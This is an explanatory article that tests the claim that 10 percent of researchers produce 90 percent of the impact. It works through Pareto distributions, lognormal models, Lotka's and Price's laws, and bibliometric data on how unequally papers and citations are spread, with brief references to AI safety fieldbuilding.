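# Do 10 Percent of Researchers Produce 90 Percent of the Impact? The Pareto Principle in Research and in AI Safety

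## What does it mean that 10 percent of researchers produce 90 percent of the impact?

The Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule, is the rule of thumb that about 80 percent of an effect comes from about 20 percent of its causes. For example, a fifth of a company's customers might bring in four fifths of its sales. People who talk about research often use a steeper version, the 90/10 claim, in which a tenth of the researchers in a field produce nine tenths of its impact. Funders, employers and people choosing a career care about this because, if the claim is true and they can tell in advance who will be in the top tenth, finding one such person is worth more than finding dozens of others. People make this or a similar claim about AI safety too. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the field needs more people and that talent is often "heavy-tailed",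 meaning that a few very productive people account for much of the total.

### From Pareto's incomes to the 80/20 rule

The Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto first published his law of incomes in January 1895 (Maccabelli, *Measuring Inequality*, 2009). For each level of income, he counted the people who earned more. According to Persky's *Retrospectives* (1992), his figures came from England, Paris, Peru, several German states and a number of Italian cities, and each set fell close to a straight line with much the same slope when plotted on logarithmic scales. Altmann's *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives the slope as about 1.5, which means that when the income level doubles, the number of people above it falls to about 35 percent of what it was. Statisticians call this pattern a power law.

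That law does not specifically imply an 80/20 split. If a slope of 1.5 held at every income level, the richest fifth would receive about 58 percent of all income. Pareto thought that economists should provisionally accept his law as universal, but they have since found many exceptions, as The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Vilfredo Pareto* notes. Maccabelli adds that the law still describes the upper end of the wealth distribution well.

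The 80/20 rule is usually traced to Pareto, who is supposed to have noticed that a fifth of the people owned four fifths of the land. The place and date vary between accounts. Press (2025), in *Pareto's Doubtful 80/20 Rule*, found versions set in England and in Italy, in 1897 and in 1907. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, sets the story in Italy in 1906 and adds that a fifth of the pods in Pareto's garden held four fifths of the peas. The column also describes the 80/20 rule as "little more than a folk theorem".

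Press found that nearly every modern reference to the rule leads back to Joseph Juran, an American engineer and management consultant. In *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa*, Juran (1974) explained how he came to name the rule after Pareto. As a young engineer in the 1920s, he noticed that a few kinds of defect accounted for most of the trouble in manufacturing, and he later saw the same pattern in absenteeism and in the causes of car accidents. In the late 1930s, a manager at General Motors showed him that the company's executive salaries closely fitted one of Pareto's models. Juran remembered the name and used it as a short label for the general pattern in his 1951 *Quality Control Handbook*. He checked what Pareto had done only after colleagues challenged him. Pareto had studied wealth and had not intended his models for other fields, so Juran had made that extension himself.

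Juran also coined the phrase "vital few and trivial many", and later changed "trivial" to "useful". The later wording is safer for research, since someone who produces a small share of a field's output may still do work that other researchers need.

Both 80/20 and 90/10 are rules of thumb. The numbers in each pair happen to add to 100, which makes them catchy, but they don't have to, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of what those people produce. Press gives the example of a group in which 20 percent of the people do 63.24 percent of the work.

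Still, every group has one pair that does add to 100. As you go down a ranking of researchers from most to least productive, the share of people counted and the share of output they produced both rise from 0 to 100 percent. Their sum therefore passes 100 on the way to 200, though in a small group it may only come close to exactly 100. If everyone is equally productive, this happens at 50/50, and the more unequal the group, the earlier it happens. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, proves this in general and concludes that the real question is which pair a group has. He also advises against using 80/20 as a universal yardstick.

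### A field of 100 people

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who together produce 100 units of impact, whatever a unit is. If the 90/10 claim is true of this field, ten researchers produce 90 units, or 9 each on average. The other ninety produce 10 units, or about 0.11 each on average. The average researcher in the top ten therefore produces 81 times as much as the average researcher in the other ninety.

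The *top share* is the fraction of a group's total output that comes from its most productive members, such as the top tenth or the top hundredth. If 10 percent of researchers produce 90 percent of the impact, the top 10 percent have a share of 90 percent. If all researchers were equally productive, that share would be 10 percent, the lowest possible. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of research on the subject, recommends using top shares rather than trying to decide which mathematical curve the data follow, because several curves often fit about equally well.

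The gap between the two groups grows much faster than you would expect from the slogans. In the table below, the field's average output is always 1 unit.

| Rule | Average in the top group | Average among the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 70/30 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 80/20 | 4 | 0.25 | 16 to 1 |
| 90/10 | 9 | 0.11 | 81 to 1 |

Press worked out the 80/20 case and found it hard to believe of an ordinary office. If the hard workers there put in eight hours a day, everyone else would be doing about half an hour. The ratio between the two groups' output per person is about five times as large at 90/10 as at 80/20.

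The figure of 81 is the ratio between the two groups' averages. Hippeläinen shows that it is also the smallest possible ratio between the best and the worst researcher in a 90/10 field. At least one of the top ten must produce 9 units or more, and at least one of the other ninety must produce about 0.11 units or less. The ratio is exactly 81 only if everyone within each group produces the same amount.

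The top 10 percent's share of impact doesn't show how much the researchers within that group differ. In a field where 100 researchers produce 100 units of impact, one person might produce 60 units and the next nine a total of 30, or the top ten might produce 9 each. Both fields fit the 90/10 claim, but the top 1 percent produce 60 percent of the impact in the first and 9 percent in the second. A funder would want to know which kind of field it is supporting.

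The typical researcher produces much less than the mean, which is 1 unit, since 100 people produce 100 units. If output is equal within each group, the top 10 people produce 9 units each and the other 90 produce about 0.11 each. Even if output varies within the groups, the person in fiftieth place can produce at most a quarter of a unit, because the forty people from eleventh to fiftieth place have at most 10 units between them.

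### What the claim leaves open

Two people can agree on "90/10" and mean quite different things by it. In the same group of a hundred researchers, the top ten can account for 90 percent of the impact or 10 percent, depending on what one counts and when.

*Output* is what a researcher produces, such as papers. *Impact* is the difference their work makes. Suppose the top ten researchers in a field of 100 produce 90 percent of the impact, and each of them writes three papers while everyone else writes one. The top ten then write 30 of the field's 120 papers, or 25 percent. Nobody can measure impact directly, so people often count citations, an imperfect substitute. 80,000 Hours points out that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, for example if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

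Unlike a count of papers, impact can also be negative. Press assumes "as a courtesy" that no worker lowers the total. That may not hold in research, where a misleading result can waste years of other people's work. If the lower ninety researchers did 10 units of net harm, the field's total would be 80 units and the top ten's 90 units would be 112.5 percent of it. A percentage share would then no longer describe the field sensibly.

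The top tenth's share also depends on who counts as a member of the field. Suppose that 80 of the 100 published something once and moved on to other jobs, and that each of them produced 0.11 units. If we count only the twenty who do research full-time, ten people have 9 units each and ten have 0.11, which makes 91.1 units in all. The top tenth is now two people, who produce 18 units. Their share is just under 20 percent, down from 90, even though everyone's output is the same. Anyone who counts everyone who has ever published a paper will therefore find a more unequal field than someone who counts only the staff of research groups.

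The length of time matters just as much, because a single year's figure doesn't show whether the same people are at the top every year. Suppose that each year, in a field of 100 researchers, ten people each make a breakthrough worth 9 units and the other ninety produce 0.11 units each. The top 10 percent then account for 90 percent of each year's impact. If the same ten people make the breakthroughs every year, the top share is 90 percent over any period. If a different ten make them each year, then after ten years everyone has had one good year and nine ordinary ones, for a total of about 10 units each, and the top share over the decade is 10 percent.

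All the shares so far have been *ex post*, meaning that they describe results that are already in. An *ex ante* share describes what one could have expected of people beforehand. The standard illustration, which 80,000 Hours uses, is a lottery, where a few tickets win nearly all the money but every ticket had the same chance before the draw. If luck alone decided which ten of the hundred researchers succeeded, each would have an expected output of 1 unit. The top share would then be 90 percent ex post and 10 percent ex ante.

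Partial knowledge gives a share in between. Suppose a funder knows that all ten successes will come from a group of twenty people but can't tell which of the twenty will succeed. Each person then has an expected output of about 4.6 units, so any ten of them have an expected output of about 46 units, and the ex ante top share is 46 percent. Funders and employers have to decide before the results are in, so the ex ante share should guide them. 80,000 Hours similarly concludes that the inequality has little practical importance to the extent that luck produces it.

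Finally, a person's share of the total is different from what they add to it. The *average contribution* is the field's total divided by the number of people, here 1 unit. A person's *marginal contribution* is the field's total with them minus its total without them. Suppose a 101st researcher joins and does work that appears to be worth 1 unit, but somebody else would have done most of it anyway, so the total rises from 100 units to only 100.3. The newcomer's marginal contribution is 0.3 units, even though the average is still about 1. Similarly, if a top researcher gets credit for a discovery worth 9 units that a rival would have made a year later, the field gains only the value of having it a year earlier.

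A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, raises this problem with AI safety in mind. *Does EA have a model for scientific impact* asks how much a worker of middling productivity can do for a field. It suggests that doubling a field of 1,000 people would probably less than double its impact, because people would have to spend more time communicating and the first thousand are already working on many of the best problems. The average of 1 unit is therefore a poor guide to what a middling researcher would add to a 90/10 field. At most a fifth of the field produces that much, and even those researchers may add less than they produce.

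## What distribution would give the top 10 percent a 90 percent share?

In the example of a 90/10 field, researchers had only two levels of output, 9 units and 0.11 units. Real output takes many values in between, so the top 10 percent's share depends on the shape of the whole distribution. People who study research output mostly argue about two shapes, the power law and the lognormal. Either can produce a 90/10 split, but only with extreme parameter values, and the resulting fields look quite different.

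### The top share of a power law

In a power law, or Pareto distribution, everyone produces at least some minimum output. The share of people who produce more than x times the minimum is x to the power of minus alpha. With an alpha of 1.5, the slope of Pareto's income data, 10 percent of people produce more than 4.64 times the minimum. With a smaller alpha, more people produce far more than the minimum.

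To get the top share, we also need averages. In a Pareto distribution, the people above any cutoff produce on average alpha/(alpha − 1) times that cutoff. If alpha is 1.5, this is three times. The top tenth therefore average 3 × 4.64, or 13.9 times the minimum. The field as a whole averages 3 times the minimum, because for the field as a whole the cutoff is the minimum itself. The top tenth's share is a tenth of 13.9/3, which is 46 percent. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the share of the top fraction q:

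top share = q^(1 − 1/alpha)

Newman derives this formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, as do Taleb and Douady (2014) in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*. (Newman, like many physicists, uses alpha plus 1 as the exponent.) An 80/20 split requires an alpha of ln 5/ln 4, or about 1.16, as *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) notes. The table gives this and other cases.

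| Alpha | Share of the top 10 percent | Share of the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.43 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.16 (80/20) | 73% | 53% |
| 1.048 (90/10) | 90% | 81% |

In a power law, the same split recurs within each top group. If the top 10 percent of researchers produce 90 percent of the impact, then the top 10 percent of that group produce 90 percent of that 90 percent. Someone who believes that research follows a 90/10 power law should therefore also believe that the top 1 percent of researchers produce 81 percent of the impact, as shown in the last row.

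An alpha of 1.05 is also close to the limit at which the formula stops making sense, because the distribution has no finite average when alpha is 1 or below. Newman explains that any real group still has an average, but it can differ enormously from one group to the next because it depends on whoever is at the very top. Newman estimated an alpha of about 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003. If everyone's wealth followed that distribution, the richest tenth would own 81 percent of the total, so a field with a 90/10 split would be more unequal.

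### The top share of a lognormal

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. This happens when output is the product of many independent factors. The curve's spread, sigma, determines how unequal the group is. A researcher one standard deviation above the middle of the curve produces 2.7 times the median output if sigma is 1, and 7.4 times if sigma is 2.

The top share has a simple formula here too. Suppose you weight each person by their output, so that someone with ten papers counts ten times. For a lognormal, this slides the bell curve to the right by sigma standard deviations and leaves its shape unchanged. The share of output that comes from above a given point is then the part of the shifted curve that lies above that point:

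top share = Φ(sigma − z)

Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point where the top group begins. For the top 10 percent z is 1.28, and for the top 1 percent it is 2.33. Because 90 percent of the curve lies below 1.28, the top 10 percent have a 90 percent share when sigma − 1.28 equals 1.28, so sigma must be about 2.56.

| Sigma | 90th percentile relative to the median | Share of the top 10 percent | Share of the top 1 percent |
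|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 12% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 22% | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.6 times | 30% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 39% | 9% |
| 1.28 | 5.2 times | 50% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 6.8 times | 59% | 20% |
| 2 | 13 times | 76% | 37% |
| 2.56 | 27 times | 90% | 59% |

Statisticians usually class every lognormal as heavy-tailed, whatever its sigma. But in the first row the top tenth produce 12 percent, hardly more than the 10 percent they would produce if everyone were equal. So a funder who hears that research output is heavy-tailed or lognormal learns almost nothing until someone estimates sigma.

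The last row describes a strange field, in which a researcher at the 90th percentile produces 27 times as much as the median researcher. The mean is also 27 times the median, so nine researchers in ten produce less than the average.

In a 90/10 power law, by contrast, the 90th percentile is only 4.6 times the median. Most researchers are fairly similar, and the inequality comes from a very small number with far more impact than the rest. About 4 percent of researchers exceed the mean. To someone checking a 90/10 claim against their own experience of a field, good researchers should seem vastly better than ordinary ones if the distribution is lognormal. If it is a power law, they might seem only a few times better, but one or two people should be far ahead of everyone else.

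### Lotka's law and Price's law

The American statistician Alfred Lotka proposed the first law of scientific output in 1926. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) describes his method. Lotka counted the entries for each name under the letters A and B in a ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which gave him 6,891 chemists with 22,934 works. He also counted 1,325 physicists in a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900. He credited joint papers only to the senior author.

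Lotka concluded that the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 61 percent of all authors would then write a single paper, compared with 58 percent in his chemistry data.

Lotka's law corresponds to an alpha of exactly 1, where the average number of papers per author is infinite unless there is a limit on how many one person can write, so the top share depends on that limit. With a limit of 30 papers, the top tenth of authors write 44 percent of all papers. The share rises to 55 percent with a limit of 100 and to 68 percent with a limit of 1,000. Reaching 90 percent would require a limit of around 13 billion. Nobody could write that many papers, so Lotka's law, which people often cite as proof of how unequal science is, can't give a 90/10 split in the number of papers in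 any real field.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested another rule, that half of a field's papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. The top 10 percent would write half the papers in a field of 100 authors, and the top 1 percent would write half in a field of 10,000. Price's law implies that a field gets more unequal as it grows. To match it, a power law would need an alpha of 1.43 in the field of 100 and 1.18 in the field of 10,000.

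Price's law can't hold for two identical fields and also for the two combined. Suppose each field has 100 people, and ten people in each write half the papers. In the combined field of 200, the law requires the top 14 people to write half. Those 14 are the top seven from each field, and they can't write as much as the top ten from each unless the other three in each field wrote nothing.

Price's law also fits the data badly. The square root of Lotka's 6,891 chemists is 83. Chemists with more than 30 works produced 17 percent of the total, and even on generous assumptions about those just below them, the top 83 can't have written more than about a quarter. The fit is worse in a much larger dataset. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) analysed the papers of 401,445 mathematicians, who averaged 7.2 each. The square root is 634, and their fitted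 curve implies that the top 634 wrote about 5 percent of the papers, rather than the half that Price's law predicts.

### Why a straight line does not prove a power law

Lotka, like Pareto, relied on a straight line on logarithmic scales and took the exponent from its slope. A power law always gives such a line, but other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 numbers each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution (in which large values are much rarer than in the other two), and all three plots looked roughly straight.

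The slope is unreliable as well. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with an alpha of 1.5 and drew the best-fitting line through their histogram. The line gave an alpha of 1.26, and that error would raise the estimated share of the top tenth from 46 percent to 62 percent. Goldstein, Morris and Yen's *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* found a similar bias.

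Lotka left the most productive authors out of his fit, which matters here because top shares depend most on their output. Bensman and Smolinsky show that he fitted his line only to chemists with up to 30 works and physicists with up to 17, because so few people had more. He left out the biochemist Emil Abderhalden, for example, who had 346 works.

Clauset and colleagues proposed a three-step test to replace the straight line:

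1. Find the cutoff above which a power law fits best, since few real distributions follow one all the way down. Then estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable.
2. Measure the largest gap between the data's cumulative curve and the fitted one. This gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and it is 0 for a perfect fit. Then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, around 2,500 for good precision, and measure the same gap for each. If fewer than a tenth of them fit as badly as the real data, reject the power law.
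3. Compare the power law with its rivals, such as the lognormal, to see under which of them the data are more probable. Often the difference is too small to decide.

They tried this on 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the second step. The fortunes of the richest Americans, which Newman had used, were among the seven that failed. After the third step, only one power law was truly convincing, the one for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. The test ruled out a lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files sent over the web.

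The data on mathematicians' papers are typical. A power law fitted well only for the 988 people with more than 133 papers, a quarter of 1 percent of the total. Its alpha was 3.3, far above the 1.05 that a 90/10 split requires. A lognormal was also plausible for this group.

With samples of only about 100, the test couldn't reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution. Data on a field of 100 researchers therefore can't show that the field follows a power law.

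### Power law or lognormal?

Lotka's chemistry data are still the standard example of a power law, but they may not follow one. The statistician Herbert Sichel argued that a curve that falls off faster at the top fits them better. According to *Limit Shape of the Generalized Inverse Gaussian-Poisson Distribution* (2023), Sichel's curve fits moderately productive authors but fails above about 90 papers. Much of the argument about the shape of the tail therefore concerns only five chemists, who wrote 95, 107, 109, 114 and 346 papers.

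In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues fitted eleven distributions to the paper counts of 26,876 holders of a prestigious Brazilian research fellowship (*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*). The lognormal was the closest fit, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.0085, and the Pareto was the worst, with 0.3019.

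The lognormal's advantage over a power law is smaller than those numbers suggest. A Pareto curve always peaks at its minimum, so it treats the lowest number of papers as the most common. Everyone in this group had at least ten papers, and the fitted lognormal peaks at about 39, so a Pareto over the full range was unlikely to fit well. A power law applied only above a cutoff fit much better, with a distance of 0.0181, although it had to fit only part of the data.

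The size of sigma, 0.75, matters more for the 90/10 claim. It gives the top tenth about 30 percent of the papers. But the sample includes only successful researchers with careers of ten years or more. A whole field would be more unequal, because it would also include the many people who publish once or twice and stop. Papers may also be distributed much more equally than their impact.

The distribution can also depend on whether we measure papers or researchers. Perc (2010), in *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields*, used data on 8,359 researchers in Slovenia and their 86,443 publications. Citations per paper followed a power law for the better-cited papers, with an alpha between 1.4 and 2.1 depending on the field and institution. Researchers' h-indices mostly followed a lognormal instead. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their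 papers have at least 20 citations each.) Perc reports the same pattern for total citations per researcher, which should show inequality that the h-index hides, since one famous paper can raise an h-index by only one. One reason papers and researchers differ is that nearly everyone publishes some papers that few people read, and a researcher can collect many citations without ever writing a very successful paper.

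In *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time*, Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009) studied careers within six leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Productivity was roughly lognormal for most people, but the top 8 percent or so followed a power law with an alpha between 1.35 and 1.74. They also found more outstanding careers than the number of outstanding papers would suggest, which is hard to reconcile with Perc's result. But they counted only what a person had published in a single journal, so the two studies may be describing different things.

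My reading of this evidence would be a lognormal for most researchers, with real doubt about the top few percent.

The doubt matters most when estimating how good the very best could be. Clauset and colleagues point out that two curves can agree closely over all the available data and still give very different predictions for rare, extreme cases.

It also makes the top-share formulas risky to use. Altmann warns that figures calculated from a statistical law may match the data much less well than the law itself does. For example, with the mathematicians' alpha of 3.3, the Pareto formula gives the 988 most productive 1.5 percent of the papers. The fitted tail implies that they averaged about 190 papers each, which comes to 6.5 percent. The formula fails because it assumes that the power law holds for every mathematician, when it holds only for those 988.

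### Why a measured top share can mislead

We can also calculate the share without fitting a curve, by dividing the top tenth's output by the total. This works well when inequality is moderate. But when alpha is close to 1, as it has to be for a power law to produce a 90/10 split, the result depends heavily on luck and on the size of the group being measured.

Taleb and Douady simulated a power law with an alpha of 1.1, in which the true share of the top 1 percent is 66 percent. In samples of 1,000, the measured share averaged 41 percent, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In samples of a million it averaged 58 percent, and even in samples of 100 million it averaged only 61 percent.

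The measured share is too low on average because much of the true total comes from people so rare that most samples contain none of them. A sample that does include one gives a much higher share, but the share can't exceed 100 percent, so the occasional high result doesn't make up for all the low ones. Taleb and Douady note that lognormals have the same problem, and that it gets worse as sigma rises.

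The effect is large in a field of 100 people. If their outputs were drawn at random from a 90/10 power law, the top ten would typically have a measured share of only about 60 percent. A measured share of 60 percent in such a field is therefore consistent with a 90/10 power law, but also with a lognormal with a sigma of 1.5, which gives much the same figure.

Estimating alpha first doesn't remove the difficulty, because in this range a small error in alpha greatly changes the top 10 percent's share. That share is 90 percent when alpha is 1.05 and 74 percent when alpha is 1.15.

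Comparisons between groups of different sizes are also unreliable. Taleb and Douady prove that the measured top share of several pooled groups is on average at least as high as the weighted average of the groups' shares. A discipline can therefore look more unequal than the specialities that make it up, and a growing field can seem to become more unequal even if its underlying distribution hasn't changed.

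If the top ten of a hundred researchers in a field produced 60 percent of the impact, that was their share, and none of this changes it. This matters when a funder uses that 60 percent to predict what the next hundred researchers will do.

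## How unequal are papers and citations among scientists?

In most large studies, the top 10 percent of scientists write about half of the papers and receive 50 to 70 percent of the citations. A few measurements come much closer to 90 percent, usually because of a different choice about whom to count as a scientist or how to divide credit for joint papers.

Many researchers report inequality as a Gini coefficient instead of a top share. It is 0 if everyone has the same number of papers or citations, and close to 1 if one person has almost all of them. If output is divided equally within the top group and equally within the rest, the coefficient is the top group's share of the output minus its share of the people. At 90/10 that is 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80. Any differences within the two groups raise it, so a 90/10 field has a coefficient of at least 0.80. The coefficient is 0.91 for a 90/10 power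 law and 0.93 for a 90/10 lognormal distribution.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for top shares that a study doesn't report. If the coefficient is 0.70, for example, the top tenth can have at most 80 percent.

### Papers

In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) restate their earlier finding that the top 10 percent of Polish scientists produced about half of the country's publications, with little change over three decades. Kwiek had also found a share of about 50 percent in 11 European countries.

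The top 1 percent of scientists in Poland produced about a tenth of the publications. When the top 10 percent write half the papers, the top 1 percent would write 25 percent of them under a power law and 15 percent under a lognormal distribution. The most prolific Polish scientists are therefore less far ahead of other prolific scientists than either of these usual curves predicts.

A plain count treats a paper in an obscure journal the same as one in a leading journal, so in a 2026 study Kwiek and Roszka weighted papers by journal standing. They used 433,546 articles published between 1992 and 2021 by 144,314 Polish scientists in 15 scientific, technical and medical disciplines. Each article's weight was its journal's percentile rank, expressed as a fraction and raised to the power of 2.5, so an article in a journal at the 95th percentile counted about five times as much as one in a journal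 at the 50th. They then ranked scientists within each discipline and six-year period.

The top tenth of researchers usually produced between a third and somewhat more than half of the weighted total. Their share was often above 50 percent in medicine, physics and pharmacology, and lower in mathematics and computer science. Even this steep weighting, which favours people who publish in leading journals, doesn't bring their share near 90 percent.

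Kwiek and Roszka gave every co-author full credit for a joint paper, which is called full counting. Under fractional counting, each of four co-authors would get a quarter of a paper. The choice matters most in fields with very large teams, as Martin, Ball and colleagues (2013) showed in *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*. They used full counting to list the fifty authors with the most papers in the *Physical Review*, a family of physics journals, from 1893 to 2009. When they removed papers with fifty or more authors, which made up only 0.7 percent of the total, just one of the fifty stayed on the list.

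When Martin and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the very large teams made almost no difference to the results. By this count, the most productive 20 percent of authors had about 80 percent of the output, and the Gini coefficient was 0.70. This fits the 80/20 rule but is less unequal than 90/10. The figures may also exaggerate the inequality among physicists, because someone who published mainly in other journals looks unproductive in these data.

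### Citations

Citations are more unequal than papers, partly because scientists who write more papers also tend to get more citations per paper. In *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2010) studied scientists at all Italian universities from 2001 to 2005. They ranked the 21,505 who had published, out of 26,273 in their data, by average citations per paper, on a scale from 0 to 100 within each speciality. The 10 percent with the most papers ranked 15 to 21 points higher on average than their colleagues, depending on the adjustment for field and year.

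In a related analysis, scientists with twice as many papers had about 2.4 times as many citations. At that rate, a scientist with ten times as many papers would have nearly 18 times as many.

The gap was about 35 points when Abramo and colleagues compared only each scientist's best paper. Some of that gap would appear even if prolific authors were no better than others, because someone who writes thirty papers has more chances to write a highly cited one than someone who writes three. Extra chances can't explain the gap in average citations, which could come from better work or from prolific authors being better known.

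The best-known figures for citations as a whole come from Nielsen and Andersen's *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), which covers about 26 million papers by 4 million authors in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. The most-cited 1 percent of authors received 14 percent of all citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015, according to Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.65 to 0.70 over the same period.

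A lognormal distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 gives the top 1 percent of scientists about 20 percent of citations, close to the measured 21 percent, so it seems to fit the data reasonably well. It gives the top 10 percent an estimated 57 percent of citations. The same calculation for 2000 gives 52 percent.

Part of the increase has to do with teamwork, as the most-cited scientists put their names on more papers but shared each one with more people. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* reports that, with full counting, the top 1 percent published more papers over the period while other scientists published slightly fewer. With fractional counting, the top 1 percent didn't become more productive, and their papers didn't have more impact on average, according to the summary of the study in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023).

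A measured top share tends to rise with the size of the group, so Nielsen and Andersen also took random samples of each year's authors that were no larger than the group in 2000. Kim and colleagues (2020) warn in *Bias in Measures of Citation Inequality* that growth in the number of papers and citations may also bias measures such as the Gini coefficient.

Among early-career scientists, inequality in citations, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell from the cohort that began publishing in 1986 to that of 2003, and then rose again. *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (Sun, Caccioli and Livan, 2023) used data on more than 5 million authors in 57 disciplines who began publishing between 1986 and 2008, and compared only people who had started in the same year and discipline. It took the papers from the first five years of each person's career and counted the citations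 that each paper received within five years.

This is compatible with the rise that Nielsen and Andersen found. Their figures include the gap between newcomers and established scientists, which disappears when everyone in the comparison started in the same year. Sun and colleagues also ranked only people who published in both the first and second five years of their careers, about a fifth of the authors. Early careers could therefore have become more equal among those who stayed in research while science as a whole became less equal.

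The differences between disciplines and countries are at least as large as these changes over time. Kladakis, Mongeon and Bloch (2024), in *Citation Elites in Polytheistic and Umbrella Disciplines*, compared biologists, economists and physicists in Britain and Denmark who were still publishing in 2017 or 2018. They divided each person's citations by career length so that younger researchers could also rank highly. The Gini coefficient was 0.72 for Danish physicists and 0.81 for British ones, and in both countries it was lower for biologists and economists.

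British physics is therefore just above the minimum coefficient of 0.80 for a 90/10 field, but a lognormal distribution with a coefficient of 0.81 gives the top tenth only 72 percent of the total. Full counting probably explains part of the high coefficient in physics, since it gives physicists in large collaborations full credit for hundreds of papers to which each of them may have contributed little. The average British physicist in the study had 64 papers from a career of less than 12 years, while the average British biologist had 26 from a career of 14 years.

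### One percent of scientists and 87 percent of top papers

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found that a group much smaller than a tenth of scientists contributed to almost 90 percent of the most highly cited papers. The group consisted of people who had published something in every year from 1996 to 2011. Only 150,608 of the 15,153,100 author identifiers in the Scopus database for that period qualified, or just under 1 percent. Members of this group wrote or co-wrote 2,778 of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations (87.1 percent).

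The 87.1 percent figure counts a paper if even one of its authors belongs to the core, so it is not the core's share of output. The averages in the study imply that core members had about a fifth of all author credits (one credit for each author of each paper). If every paper with more than 1,000 citations had ten authors, and each author had an independent one-in-five chance of being in the core, about 89 percent of those papers would have at least one core member. A figure like 87.1 percent could therefore arise even if core members were no better than anyone else at writing highly cited papers.

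Core members received more citations than others. If every author gets full credit for a paper's citations, then based on the study's averages, they received about 31 percent of all citations, which is a large share for 1 percent of the people but far below 87 percent.

Core membership is also partly a result of success. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that researchers who don't publish steadily often have to quit because they can't get funding. The definition excludes anyone who started after 1996 or stopped before 2011, however good their work. The other 99 percent mostly published only briefly, and 58.2 percent of all the identifiers had papers in a single year. So the study mainly compares people who had long research careers with people who didn't.

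Only about one in 8,000 papers has more than 1,000 citations. Core members took part in 41.7 percent of all papers.

### Who counts as a scientist?

Among everyone who has ever published a paper, the top 10 percent get roughly 83 percent of citations, five times as many as the other 90 percent combined. People sometimes apply this figure to scientists in general, but it is much too high for established researchers.

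In the Scopus data, the median author outside the core had 3 citations, the average was 58, and an author at the 90th percentile had 109. By filling in the values between the published percentiles and adding the core, we can estimate that the top tenth of all 15 million identifiers had about 86 percent of the citations. This estimate is uncertain, but the published percentiles rule out a share below about 70 percent. A similar calculation gives the top tenth about 65 percent of the author credits for papers.

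None of the other large datasets comes so close to 90/10. But many of the people at the bottom had only just started, so their papers hadn't had long to collect citations. Some weren't separate people, because Scopus sometimes splits one person's work between two identifiers.

Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar data collected in September 2026 to calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.885 for citations among the 5,973 people at Princeton with at least one citation. If citations followed a lognormal distribution with that coefficient, the most-cited tenth would have 83 percent of them, compared with 90 percent in the popular statement.

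Many of those people were graduate students and postdocs, so Frahm and Shepelyansky kept only the 2,454 with at least 500 citations. The coefficient fell to 0.802, and the top tenth of this group had 69 percent of the citations. At the eight universities in the study, the top tenth's share ranged from 52.5 to 68.8 percent. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers also subtracted 500 from everyone's count. Without the subtraction, the share at Princeton would be about 66 percent.

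Databases of papers list only authors, so all these data leave out people who publish nothing. *Which Scientific Elite* (Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues, 2009) avoided this by starting from a list of all 13,479 university researchers in Quebec. Close to a third of them had published nothing in the main international journals between 2000 and 2007. In education, 9.2 percent of all researchers wrote 80 percent of the papers, but the share was 54 percent among those who had published at least once. Leaving out the researchers who hadn't published turned education from the most unequal field in the study into the most equal one.

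Citations in the humanities in Quebec probably met the 90/10 standard. Among all humanities researchers there, 3 to 4 percent received 80 percent of the citations, and at most about a fifth received any. The top tenth must therefore have received at least 87 percent, and probably received more than 90. But many of these scholars write books or publish in French, and the database covered only journal articles and included few French-language journals, so missing data may explain much of the apparent inequality.

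In the natural sciences, engineering and health, where the coverage is better, 15 to 20 percent of all researchers accounted for 80 percent of the citations. Among those who had published, the share was 22 to 25 percent.

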